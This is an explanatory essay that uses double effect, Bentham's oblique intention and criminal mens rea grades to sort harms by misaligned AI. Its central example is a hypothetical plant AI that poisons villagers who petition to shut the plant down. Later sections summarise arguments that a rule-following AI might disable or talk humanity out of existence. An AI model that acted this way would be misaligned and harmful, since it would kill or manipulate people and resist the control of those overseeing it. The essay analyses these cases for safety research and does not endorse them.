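# Double effect, oblique intention and mens rea applied to harm by AI systems

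## Ends, means and by-products in ethics, law and AI risk

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people, the harm may be the system's goal, a means to another goal, or a by-product of its actions that serves no goal. Moral philosophers and lawyers have sorted human wrongdoing along similar lines for centuries. Philosophers mainly use the doctrine of double effect, while criminal lawyers ask what a defendant intended, foresaw or overlooked.

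The question arises for AI because developers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They train it, and training can leave it misaligned, with goals or habits of action its developers did not intend. An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how well they score on some objective. A policy is the rule a trained system has learned for choosing an action in each situation. One system can fit both descriptions, but a policy can also produce actions without forecasting anything. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) gives the example of model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to favour and may never explicitly predict their effects. Such systems have reached superhuman strength in a variety of games.

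### One poisoning in three versions

Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a chemical plant on a river and scores it on how much product leaves the plant. The people of a village downstream drink from the river. The AI opens a valve, a toxic compound reaches the water, and most of the villagers die.

In version A the AI wants the villagers dead, meaning that their deaths count as success in themselves under the goal it acquired in training. It would give up some output to cause them. This is harm as an end, or terminal harm.

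In version B, the AI has no interest in the villagers as such, but they have petitioned to shut the plant, which would stop production. The AI poisons them so that they cannot pursue the petition and the plant stays open. This is harm as a means, or instrumental harm.

In version C, the compound is waste from a faster production process, and the river is the cheapest place to dump it. The deaths do not affect output. This is harm as a by-product, also called incidental harm or a side effect.

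The valve, the compound and the death toll are the same in all three versions, but the AI's choice depended on different things. In version B, the AI would not have opened the valve if the villagers had lost their power to close the plant. In version C, it would have opened the valve even if everyone had moved away the week before. Some researchers have built formal tests of intention out of this dependence. The AI in version C may have forecast the deaths with near certainty, forecast some risk of them, or had no representation of the village at all. This distinction makes no difference to the three AI categories, since the harm is a by-product in every case, but in criminal law almost everything can depend on it.

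### Double effect, from Aquinas to Mangan

The doctrine of double effect began as an argument about killing in self-defence. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill an attacker, because such a defence can only come from excessive self-love. Thomas Aquinas disagreed in the thirteenth century, in a passage of the *Summa Theologica* that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* treats as the origin of the principle. He argued that a single act can have two effects, one that the agent intends and another that is "beside the intention". A defender intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death is the other effect. But Aquinas held that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, even if his intention is good.

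Later Catholic writers turned this passage into a general test. In the version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, a person may perform an act that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by way of the bad one.
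4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Philosophers usually explain the test with two bomber pilots. Michael Bratman drew the pair from earlier discussions by Elizabeth Anscombe and Jonathan Bennett, according to the Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The strategic bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the bombs will also kill civilians who live nearby. Both may be equally certain that they will kill the same number of people. Yet many people judge that only the strategic bomber may go ahead, and Mangan's conditions explain why. The terror bomber uses the deaths to demoralise the enemy, whereas the strategic bomber would destroy the target just as thoroughly if every civilian had left town.

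The doctrine of double effect does not excuse every unintended harm. It requires a grave reason for causing the harm, a condition meant to rule out cases such as a physician treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Many writers add a duty to keep the harm small. In his work on the ethics of war, Michael Walzer argued that those who foresee harm to bystanders must reduce it by accepting extra risk themselves or giving up part of the benefit. Versions of the doctrine also differ in how strictly they prohibit harm as a means. In traditional Catholic use, killing an innocent person as a means is wrong whatever the stakes. A secular version can make the weaker claim that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means.

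PhilPapers' *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle as ruling out evils that the agent intends either as means or as ends. The interesting comparison, which the bombers illustrate, is between means and side effects. Killing for its own sake fails the principle without that comparison, because there is no good effect to set against the death.

### Bentham's direct and oblique intention

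Jeremy Bentham, a utilitarian with no stake in the Catholic doctrine, gave the clearest statement of the threefold split in chapter VIII of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He began by separating the intention to act from the intention to bring about the act's consequences, since a man may mean to touch another without meaning to hurt him. Likewise, the AI at the plant opens the valve deliberately in every version of the case, and the versions differ only in whether the deaths are an end, a means or a by-product.

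Bentham then divided intentional consequences into two kinds. A consequence is *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it was a link in the chain of causes that led the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional when the person considered it and thought it likely, but the prospect of producing it was not a link in that chain. Like double effect, this first division groups ends with means and separates both from foreseen side effects.

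In the next paragraph Bentham divided direct intention again. A consequence is *ultimately* intentional when it comes last in the chain, so that the certainty of it would have been enough to move the person even if nothing further followed. It is *mediately* intentional when it moved the person only because it seemed to lead to something else. Bentham thus separates consequences into ends, means and foreseen by-products.

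Bentham's example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow during a stag hunt. Bentham varied Tyrrel's state of mind but kept the shot and the death the same, much as the plant example does with the valve and the villagers' deaths. Four of his variations match the cases above.

| Harm | At the plant | Tyrrel's arrow | Bentham's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an end | Version A: the deaths are the goal | He hated the king and killed him for the pleasure of it | Directly and ultimately intentional |
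| As a means | Version B: the deaths keep the plant open | He killed the king to rob the body | Directly and mediately intentional |
| As a by-product, foreseen | Version C, where the AI forecasts the deaths | He aimed at a stag and saw that he was as likely to hit the king | Obliquely intentional |
| As a by-product, unforeseen | Version C, where the AI forecasts nothing | He had no thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it | Unintentional |

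The three categories fit Bentham's classes closely but not perfectly. Oblique intention requires foresight and a by-product in the AI sense does not, so version C could fall into either of two classes, depending on whether the AI foresaw the harm. Bentham called an incident "inexclusively" intentional when the prospect of another incident also influenced the will. An AI whose training had given weight both to output and to the villagers' deaths would fall under versions A and B together, which the three categories allow.

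Bentham treats oblique consequences as a kind of intentional consequence, whereas Mangan does not count an effect as intended if the agent merely foresees it. The strategic bomber therefore kills civilians intentionally in Bentham's usage and unintentionally in Mangan's, although the two would agree on every fact about him. English judges have spent decades on a similar problem.

### The four grades of the Model Penal Code

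Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, called mens rea. The most influential modern list of these states is in section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, wrote for state legislatures. The Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. According to Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability*, the scheme is now the dominant one in American criminal law.

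The Code has four grades of culpability, defined here for the result of an act. A person acts *purposely* when his conscious object is to cause the result. He acts *knowingly* when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow. He acts *recklessly* when he consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the result, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He acts *negligently* when he should be aware of such a risk but is not, and his failure to notice it departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take.

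A human manager at the valve can illustrate these grades. She acts purposely if she opens it to kill the villagers. She acts knowingly if the laboratory reports make her practically certain that they will die, even if she would be relieved to learn that they had survived. She is reckless if the reports describe a serious chance of deaths and she opens the valve anyway without good reason. She is negligent if she never looked at the reports and any reasonable manager would have. Purpose therefore covers harm intended either as an end or as a means, while the other grades depend on what she foresaw.

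Under the same section, proof of a higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who has to show recklessness can do it by showing purpose. Where a statute names no mental state, the minimum is recklessness. A conditional purpose normally still counts as a purpose, as when the manager resolves to poison the village only if the council votes to close the plant. The Code reserves the word "intentionally" for purpose, so a person who is practically certain that she will kill, but does not aim to, kills knowingly but not intentionally.

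### Virtual certainty in English law

English courts, by contrast, let near-certain foresight count towards intention itself. Direct intention, the simpler part of the English law, covers results that the defendant aims at, whether as means or as ends, even if he does not desire them. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, even though his ultimate goal was admirable. The result also need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss, but hits, has directly intended the death.

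Courts had far more trouble with oblique intention, which concerns results that the defendant foresees without aiming at them. They had to decide how sure he must be that the result would follow. Bentham had required only that the consequence appear likely, and for a time judges required little more. In 1960 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, restored a murder conviction because death or grievous injury was a "likely" result of what the defendant did. In *Hyam* (1974) the Lords upheld, by three to two, the conviction of a woman who had set fire to her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children. The three judges in the majority gave three different thresholds: high probability, probability, and a serious risk. Over the following decade the courts moved towards requiring near certainty.

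The settled test comes from the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the boy. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if the father must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Lords held that this phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and they substituted a conviction for manslaughter. They ruled that juries should follow a direction from a 1986 case. If the defendant may not have aimed at death or serious injury, the jury can find that he intended it only if they are sure that it was a virtually certain result of his actions, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that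 he appreciated this.

The ruling is slightly ambiguous. "May not find, unless" sets a condition for finding intention, but does not strictly oblige the jury to find it when the condition is met. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, put the effect of the direction more strongly: "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result." The ambiguity is older than *Woollin*. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, which predates the case, found two readings in a single 1985 judgment: that foresight of a certainty is intention, and that it is very strong evidence from which a jury may infer intention.

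In Lord Hailsham's version of the standard example, from *Hyam*, a man plants a bomb that will destroy an aircraft in flight so that he can collect the insurance on its cargo. He knows that everyone on board will die. As Duff notes, the deaths are neither his end nor a means to it. He would collect the same sum if the aircraft were empty. Lord Hailsham nonetheless thought it plain that the man intends the deaths, because they are inseparable from the explosion he aims at. The bomber's position is structurally similar to that of the AI in version C when it forecasts the deaths.

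The example also exposes a gap in the phrase "virtual certainty". Home-made bombs often fail, and a bomber who gives his device an even chance of going off does not foresee any deaths as virtually certain. It would be strange if the bomb's unreliability reduced his crime from murder to a lesser offence. In 1993 the Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed that a defendant intends a side effect if he knows that it would occur in the ordinary course of events *were he to succeed* in his aim. Ashton reports a further amendment from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, for a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause grievous injury and that the fire would kill the child. Under Smith's rule, nobody obliquely intends a result when his purpose is to avoid that result.

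These definitions affect both conviction and sentence. Murder in England and Wales requires an intention to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, and it carries a mandatory life sentence, which manslaughter does not. *Homicide Offences* (2026), a Law Commission consultation that closed on 30 September, proposed reserving the mandatory sentence for a new offence of first-degree murder, defined as killing with intent to kill. A killer who intended only serious injury would be guilty of second-degree murder, and the judge would have discretion over the sentence.

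### Permission, blame and threat

These schemes overlap considerably, but people use them for different purposes, and a classification that suits one purpose may be a poor guide for another.

Double effect is a test of whether an act is permitted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as advice for people who have good goals and want to know which ways of pursuing them are allowed. It naturally applies before the act, while mens rea usually applies afterwards, when the act is already known to be wrong and the remaining issue is how much blame it deserves. In *Woollin*, the dispute was over whether a father who threw his baby at a hard surface was guilty of murder. No one suggested that he was allowed to throw the baby as long as he did not aim to injure it.

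The line between permission and blame can be disputed from both sides. T. M. Scanlon and other critics of double effect hold that a bad intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, and shows only what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. If they are right, the doctrine is closer to criminal law's task of assigning blame than its defenders suppose. Conversely, criminal law sometimes uses intention to define the wrong itself. A trader may place an order on an exchange and may cancel it, but under American law it is an offence to place an order with the intent to cancel it before execution.

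The AI categories classify threats so that people can predict and prevent them. They do not settle whether an act was permissible or who is to blame. The AI in version A is a danger to the villagers wherever they go and whatever job its owners give it next. In version B, the danger extends to anyone who can interrupt production, including the plant's own engineers, and disappears for people who lose that power. In version C, it falls on whoever lives where the waste goes, and a large enough penalty for pollution in the AI's score might remove it. A safety engineer needs to know which of these dangers she faces, even if no court could convict the AI and philosophers agree that it is incapable of wrongdoing.

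The categories also do not rank threats by size. Version C, in which the deaths are a side effect, kills as many people as the other two and may be the most likely, even though law and ethics treat side effects as the milder cases. Ashton expects algorithms to do what would be criminal in a person more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a single objective and lack common sense.

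## Double effect as a way to sort AI harms

Double effect can sort the harms that AI systems cause only if the distinction between means and side effects marks a difference in the systems themselves. Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) locates this difference in how an agent's conduct responds to events. This is the best answer to the suspicion that the distinction is only one of attitude, between a person who wants a death and a person who regrets it. If it were, it might not apply to machines, which may have no attitudes.

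### Nagel on aiming at harm

Nagel imagines someone who must get his injured friends to hospital after a car accident. A woman could help but will not, and he considers twisting her small grandchild's arm until she gives in. If he does, he aims to cause pain and adjusts his actions to that aim. If the child feels nothing, he will twist harder or try the other arm. When the child cries that it hurts, he ought to stop, but he takes the cry as a sign that the method is working. By contrast, a driver who takes a rough road to the hospital may foresee that the jolting will hurt a passenger, but he does not look for a bumpier road if the passenger feels nothing.

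Nagel concludes from this that an agent who aims at evil, even as a means, lets it guide his conduct when it ought to repel him. *24.231 Ethics*, MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the book, points out that this may explain why people recoil from such acts without establishing that the acts are wrong. The notes also mention parents who punish a child to build its character. They too aim at something unpleasant, but few people object as strongly. These doubts concern Nagel's moral conclusion, not his description of aiming. Roughley's *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'* likewise separates the descriptive difference between intending and accepting a result from the moral principles that people build on it. Sorting AI harms requires only the descriptive difference.

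That description doesn't require malice or feeling. A thermostat has neither, but it keeps a room at twenty degrees by turning up the heating when someone opens a window. A policy can track a harm similarly if its actions change whenever the harm falls short. At the chemical plant, the deaths are the AI's goal in version A, a way to stop the petition in version B and a by-product of cheap dumping in version C. We could tell the three apart by changing the circumstances and seeing how the AI's actions change.

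| Change at the plant | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The villagers switch to bottled water | Looks for another way to kill them | Looks for another way to stop the petition, perhaps a lethal one | Goes on dumping, and the deaths stop |
| The council rejects the petition for good | Goes on poisoning | Stops | Goes on dumping |
| A cheaper site for the waste opens | Goes on poisoning | Goes on poisoning | Moves the waste there |

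Real policies will have this property to different degrees. One policy might have learned to open the valve whenever a petition was under way. If its training never included bottled water, it might keep poisoning the river after people had switched to bottled water, to no effect. Another policy might compensate for bottled water, a new filter and an evacuation. The more kinds of disturbance a policy corrects for, the stronger the case that it aims at the harm. A single action is poor evidence either way, because Nagel's claim concerns what the agent is ready to do if something interferes with the harm.

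Investigators' own impressions of intent can also mislead them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track worker. Observers may say the death was intended if the diversion saves a rare wildflower, but call it a side effect if the diversion saves five people. Someone who labelled an AI's misdeeds by impression could make the same mistake. Changing the circumstances and watching what the AI does would be a more neutral test.

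### The four conditions applied to a misaligned system

Mangan's four conditions concern the act itself, the agent's intention, the means and proportion. A misaligned system will usually fail the conditions on the act and on proportion, whatever its aim.

Whether the act itself is permissible depends somewhat on how it is described. Opening a valve is morally indifferent, but releasing a toxic compound into drinking water is hard to describe as innocent. A misaligned system may also be deceiving its owners or defying their instructions when it acts, which counts against the act regardless of its effects.

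Proportion is more clear-cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Peter Cataldo's list of what the Catholic tradition weighs: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the obligation to prevent it is. Even in version C, if the AI forecasts the deaths, every item counts against it, and the only benefit is some extra product. An older formulation adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so, and the AI could have done this by paying to send the waste elsewhere.

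So the doctrine permits none of the three poisonings. The conditions on intention and means still tell them apart. Version A fails on intention but not on means, since no good effect comes about through the deaths. Version B fails on both, because the AI intends the deaths and keeps the plant open by way of them. Version C passes both. (Version B's result assumes that the deaths themselves are the means, and not merely the villagers' silence, an assumption that the closeness problem puts in doubt and that led Warren Quinn to reformulate the doctrine.)

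Mangan's conditions apply only to acts whose bad effects the agent foresees. If the AI in version C has no representation of the village, double effect doesn't cover its conduct, and any complaint has to be about the people who built it or put it in charge.

With better goals, the same AI could pass all four conditions. Suppose pressure is building in a tank, an explosion would kill hundreds, and the AI vents the gas across a field where one walker will probably die. The AI acts to prevent the explosion, the walker's death does not help prevent it, and saving hundreds of lives is a grave reason. To make this judgement itself, a machine would need a version of the doctrine that a computer could check.

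### A computable version from 2017

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote such a version in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. Other researchers had already expressed the doctrine in logic programs, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord objected that ordinary logic mishandles statements about what an agent knows or intends. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and an agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is. A system that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate can substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and prove that the agent knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the starting assumption.

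Their alternative is the deontic cognitive event calculus. The event calculus records which facts hold at which times and how actions start or end them. Their extension adds operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. An action complies with double effect if it meets five clauses:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its net utility, added up as far as a chosen time horizon, exceeds a positive threshold.
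3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
5. The agent would rather not be in a situation that forces the choice.

The fifth clause has no counterpart in Mangan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it out of the formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute.

The fourth clause needs a test for whether the harm was a means to the good effect. Their test removes from the system's knowledge every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means to it; otherwise it was a side effect. They concede that the definition is "far from perfect". It works poorly when the same object appears in both effects, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks. Removing the statements about the window would remove the breakage whatever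 the bat did.

They tried the system on two trolley cases from a set that psychologists had used with human subjects. In both, a trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first case, a switch can send it down a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push that third person in front of it. Each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so saving two people while killing one satisfies the second clause with a net gain of 1. A theorem prover confirmed that using the switch complies with the doctrine and pushing the person does not. The two cases differed only in the clause on means. If the third person were absent, the switch would still save the two, but in the second case there would be nothing to stop the trolley.

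The same test appears to misclassify version B of the plant case. If we remove the villagers and everything they do from the AI's knowledge, there is no petition and the plant stays open. The test therefore classifies the deaths as a side effect, even though the AI poisoned the villagers to stop them. Although the test identifies harm to people whose presence is useful to the AI, it misses harm to people who are in the way. This is a serious weakness if the worry is about AI systems that remove opposition.

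Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also assumed in their simulations that the agent had good intentions. They gave it an obligation to save the two people, and the logic derived its intention to save them from its belief in that obligation. A misaligned system's intentions cannot be inferred from its specification.

### Triple effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also discuss the doctrine of triple effect, which they take from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Kamm proposed it for cases where most people accept an act even though the harm seems to be a means. In the usual example, a side track loops back towards the people in danger, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits someone on the loop. Kamm argues that a person can act *because* a harm will occur without acting *in order that* it occur. The doctrine allows such an act as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

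The distinction matters for machines because it separates relying on a harm from steering towards it. Suppose that dumping waste would normally provoke a lawsuit that closed the plant, and that the AI dumps only because it forecasts that nobody will be left to sue. It relies on the deaths, because it would not have dumped without them. But if it would not take further steps to ensure the deaths, such as raising the dose when some villagers recover, it does not aim at them in Nagel's sense. Most people would find this AI about as alarming as the one in version B, and its harm would be just as disproportionate. But an engineer who tested only whether the AI would have acted without the deaths could not tell the two AIs apart.

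### What the checker would need to know

Whether a system complies with double effect depends on its intentions as well as its utilities and actions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving systems with the same utilities and options, one of which has learned to like killing dogs and does so when it can. Each has to hit either a human or a dog, and each hits the dog. Only the system that doesn't like killing dogs complies. A checker cannot work out intentions from utilities alone, since most people would value winning a million dollars highly without intending to win it.

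They therefore require at least a "gray box", a system whose intentions and prohibitions an outsider can establish. They think verification is impossible for a complete black box, because asking such a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

Companies have since moved towards black-box systems, building the leading ones by training large neural networks, so no programmer writes down the resulting intentions. D'Alessandro (2024) notes in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that language models have shown promise at classifying acts into the categories that duty-based theories use, and that researchers have begun combining hand-written constraints with learned ones. But a model's ability to classify a described act as using someone as a means does not show the model's own aims. The 2017 system is now mainly of historical interest, though its requirement of access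 to intentions remains hard to meet.

### Agents without duties

Philosophers devised double effect for agents who have duties. Linda Eggert, who writes about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, asks whether principles of permissible harming apply to machines that choose whom to harm but have no duties. Rights and duties usually go together. For example, a driver who recklessly kills a pedestrian violates her right by breaching his duty. If a machine has no duties, it is hard to say how it could violate anyone's rights. Yet being harmed by a machine seems different from being struck by lightning. Eggert considers giving up the link between rights and duties, or programming machines to behave as if they had duties, and finds both unsatisfying. A machine that follows a moral rulebook does not recognise moral reasons as such, or care whether it gets the decision right.

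Eggert also raises a puzzle about means. Pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley may be wrong partly because of what it shows about the person who pushes. If a robot lacks whatever makes this true of a person, that part of the wrong disappears, and the push might be permissible for the robot. People could then make a forbidden act permissible by delegating it to a robot. She suggests that rules for machines might rest on the rights of potential victims, as a flat ban on killing civilians would, and treats delegation as a matter of what humans owe one another.

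How serious this problem is depends on why one accepts the doctrine. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, grounds it in a natural law theory on which free choices form a person's character. A person sets his will on a death by choosing it, even with regret and only as a means, but not by accepting it as a side effect. This rationale would not cover an AI without free choice. *Objective Double Effect* bases the doctrine on how the harm and the benefit are related. On this view, benefits to some people count less in favour of an act, or not at all, if they come at the expense of others. That reading could apply to an AI regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

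Another of Moschella's reasons applies more easily to AI. Every choice damages some good indirectly, if only by neglecting it, so no agent could obey an absolute ban on causing damage, whereas a ban on *intending* damage can be absolute because an agent can always comply. Any absolute rule for an AI system must likewise be one the system can always obey.

Nagel's moral argument concerns the agent's own perspective, so Eggert's puzzle affects it too. But his description of aiming does not depend on duties, since the AI in version B adjusts its conduct to silence the villagers whether or not it owes them anything. Eggert herself needs a distinction of this kind, because she argues that when an autonomous weapon destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby, people cannot morally assess the deaths without knowing why the weapon acted as it did.

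### Whether rule-following would make an AI safe

Double effect could be built into AI systems as well as used to classify what they do, perhaps as part of a wider deontology, a moral theory based on duties and prohibitions. D'Alessandro argues that an AI could faithfully follow a respectable deontology and still threaten human survival, even though many such theories look safe because they make avoiding harm central.

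His main argument starts from a principle that many deontologists accept, that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a comparable benefit. Killing one person to save one other is wrong, for example, though killing one to save a million may not be. Parents help to cause all the pains and pleasures of the life they create. Even if the pleasures are greater, they are rarely greater by enough to justify the pains, so the principle implies that procreation is wrong. An argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extends the problem to everyday acts, which slightly change when people conceive and so affect who comes to exist and what harms those people suffer and cause. Almost any action then seems forbidden. Mogensen and MacAskill meant this as a challenge to deontologists, not as advice, but an AI that took such reasoning seriously might conclude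 that a world without people was the morally safest one.

An obvious objection is that deontological rules are agent-relative, meaning that they restrict only what each agent itself does. An AI that thought procreation wrong would then refuse to help with it but leave humans alone. D'Alessandro answers that some philosophers read these rules as requiring an agent to minimise its own violations over time. If the AI expected humans to use it to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds, disabling about 10 billion people now might seem a small wrong compared with helping to create 10²³ or more. Even if it rejected that reading, it could try to persuade humanity to stop having children, and a superhumanly persuasive system might succeed.

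Double effect would rule out disabling people so that they cannot give future orders, because this harms them as a means, and the traditional doctrine forbids doing that to an innocent person whatever the stakes. It would not clearly rule out persuasion.

A designer could also add safety rules that override the moral theory. D'Alessandro thinks this is harder than it sounds. A rule against any act with some chance of serious harm forbids nearly everything. A rule against acts above a certain probability of harm gives no guidance when every option is above it, even if the choice is between a thousand deaths and extinction. Weakening the principle about harms and benefits might help, but the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. He considers a libertarian deontology based on self-ownership more promising in some respects, since creating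 people is not obviously a way of using them. But that theory might not easily justify stopping a hobbyist from engineering a deadly virus at home.

Other replies dispute the premises. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that deontologists must accept that nearly all action is wrong only if they must also accept that procreation is wrong. Most deontologists reject the claim about procreation, so they can reject the claim about action too. D'Alessandro believes that Charlotte Unruh has answered the argument about everyday acts by arguing that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour raises nobody's prior risk of harm. But these replies show what a careful philosopher can say, and he is worried about what an AI would do. People who find that their theory favours extinction usually take this as evidence against the theory, and he doubts that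 we can rely on an AI to do the same.

His argument is strongest against the hope that good rules are enough. It does not count against using double effect to classify harms, because investigators would use the classification and the machine would not have to follow it.

### Consequences and proportion

Consequentialists object that only outcomes matter. The villagers die in all three versions, so on this view it makes no difference whether the AI aimed at their deaths. Nagel took the objection seriously. From the standpoint of the overall good, an agent chooses among possible states of the world as if taking a multiple-choice test, and picks the best one even if reaching it requires harming someone as a means. Nagel thought the conflict between this standpoint and the agent's own had no natural resolution. T. M. Scanlon and Judith Jarvis Thomson, for other reasons, reject the doctrine as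 an account of which acts are permissible.

Sorting AI harms does not require resolving the conflict. Consequentialists care about what will happen, and the table of changes at the plant gives different forecasts for each version. Bottled water ends the deaths in version C but may only change the method in version A. So a consequentialist can use the distinction without giving it any moral weight of its own.

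A narrower objection is that proportion alone settles the verdicts. The doctrine condemns version C because the deaths are far out of proportion to the extra product, and it would condemn versions A and B on the same ground, so the distinction between means and side effects seems unnecessary. The best reply comes from the two trolley cases, where the verdicts differ even though the same numbers of people die and are saved. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation, the switch and the push both passed the utility clause, and only the clause on means distinguished them.

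Moschella replies differently, denying that proportion is judged by adding up benefits and harms. Trolley cases make it seem that way because the people in them are anonymous. If the one person on the side track is your eight-year-old daughter and the five are escaped murderers, you can no longer decide just by counting people. On her view, basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure, so the proportion condition cannot be a utilitarian calculation that makes the rest of the doctrine redundant.

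This reply is harder to make for machines. An optimizer that scores every outcome on one scale already has a common measure, and the 2017 formalisation turns proportion into the kind of sum that Moschella rejects. For a misaligned system, the objection is also largely right about permission, because a test of proportion alone would forbid all three poisonings. However, the plant's owners could not learn from that test whether closing off the river would stop the AI or lead it to look for another way to kill.

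## The four grades of mens rea as a way to sort AI harms

The Model Penal Code's four grades depend on whether a person aimed at a result and, if he did not, on how likely he thought it was. Double effect mainly concerns the aim, so the grades should be more informative about harms nobody aimed at, which may include most harms AI systems cause.

The table below treats the AI at the chemical plant as if it were a human defendant. Whether anyone should treat it that way is a separate dispute, but doing so here shows where the schemes agree and differ. Version C, in which the deaths are a by-product of cheap dumping, has four rows because its grade depends on the probability the AI assigned to a fatal poisoning.

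| Case at the plant | AI category | Model Penal Code | Double effect | English murder law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the deaths are the goal | End | Purpose | Intended | Direct intention |
| B: the deaths keep the plant open | Means | Purpose | Intended | Direct intention |
| C: the AI forecasts deaths at 0.999 | By-product | Knowledge | Side effect | Jury may find intention |
| C: the AI forecasts deaths at 0.2 | By-product | Recklessness | Side effect | No intention |
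| C: the AI forecasts nothing, but a competent engineer would say 0.2 | By-product | Negligence | Not covered | No intention |
| C: the AI forecasts nothing, and no engineer would have seen the danger | By-product | None | Not covered | No intention |

Double effect doesn't cover the last two rows because it applies only to harms the agent foresees. The last row describes an accident, and the Code has no grade for accidents. Only a strict liability offence, which requires no guilty state of mind for at least part of the crime, could apply to it.

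### Purpose covers both ends and means

The AI's goal differs between versions A and B, but both get the same grade. The English case usually cited for this is *R v Smith* (1960), about the man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. Ashton cites it for the rule that a person directly intends any intermediate result he needs to bring about to reach his goal. In *Inferenta v R* (1972), a corruption case in the Bahamas Court of Appeal, the Attorney General relied on *Smith* to argue that acting "corruptly" means intending to enter into a corrupt bargain. On that reading, the person's reason for wanting the bargain doesn't matter. English judges have disagreed about the word "corruptly", so *Smith* is more useful as an illustration of the general rule about means than as proof of it.

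The rule that purpose includes results wanted only as a means is easy to defend. A contract killer usually has nothing against his victim and kills for the fee. If purpose covered only results wanted for their own sake, he would not have killed purposely, and neither would most robbers who shoot a guard. Lawyers treat the further reason, such as the fee, as motive, which may affect the sentence but usually doesn't decide guilt.

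But the further reason can be the most useful thing to know for someone trying to control the AI. If the plant's owners knew only that the AI had acted purposely, they could not tell whether the poisoning would stop once the council had rejected the petition. They would need Bentham's distinction between ultimate and mediate intention, which the Code's grades leave out.

### Three grades of by-product

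The law makes finer distinctions among by-products. An AI that puts the probability of a fatal poisoning at 0.999 and dumps the waste anyway is practically certain of the result, so it acts with knowledge. If it puts the probability at 0.2, it is aware of a serious risk but far from certain, so it is reckless as long as the risk is also unjustifiable. A surgeon may accept a 0.2 chance of killing a patient who would otherwise die, but making a little extra product does not justify that risk. An AI that does not forecast the poisoning at all can at most be negligent, and only because a competent engineer in its place would have put the risk at 0.2.

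Neither the Code nor the English cases specify a probability for practical or virtual certainty. Jurors can manage without one, but an engineer who wants to flag "knowing" harms in an AI's logs has to pick a threshold, and so decide whether a forecast of 0.9 counts.

She would also have to decide which event the forecast is about. Suppose a weaker compound gives each of 1,000 villagers an independent 0.01 chance of dying. The AI looks reckless about each villager's death but certain that someone will die, since the chance of at least one death is above 0.999. The same puzzle sometimes arises with human defendants, since the builder of a long enough tunnel can be almost sure that some worker will die. It may be common with AI, because one policy can run in many places. If 5,000 plants use the same AI and each accepts an independent 0.001 risk of a fatal leak, the chance of at least one leak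 is about 0.993. Each copy might be taking a risk too small to count as reckless, while the company that sells the AI is close to certain that people will die.

Critch and Russell (2023) conclude in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks from AI to whole societies, that an AI system should adjust its behaviour to how many copies of it are running. A chatbot that persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies giving the same advice create a terrible crowd. A system that made this adjustment would also have better grounds for estimating the total risk, bringing it closer to knowledge in the Code's sense.

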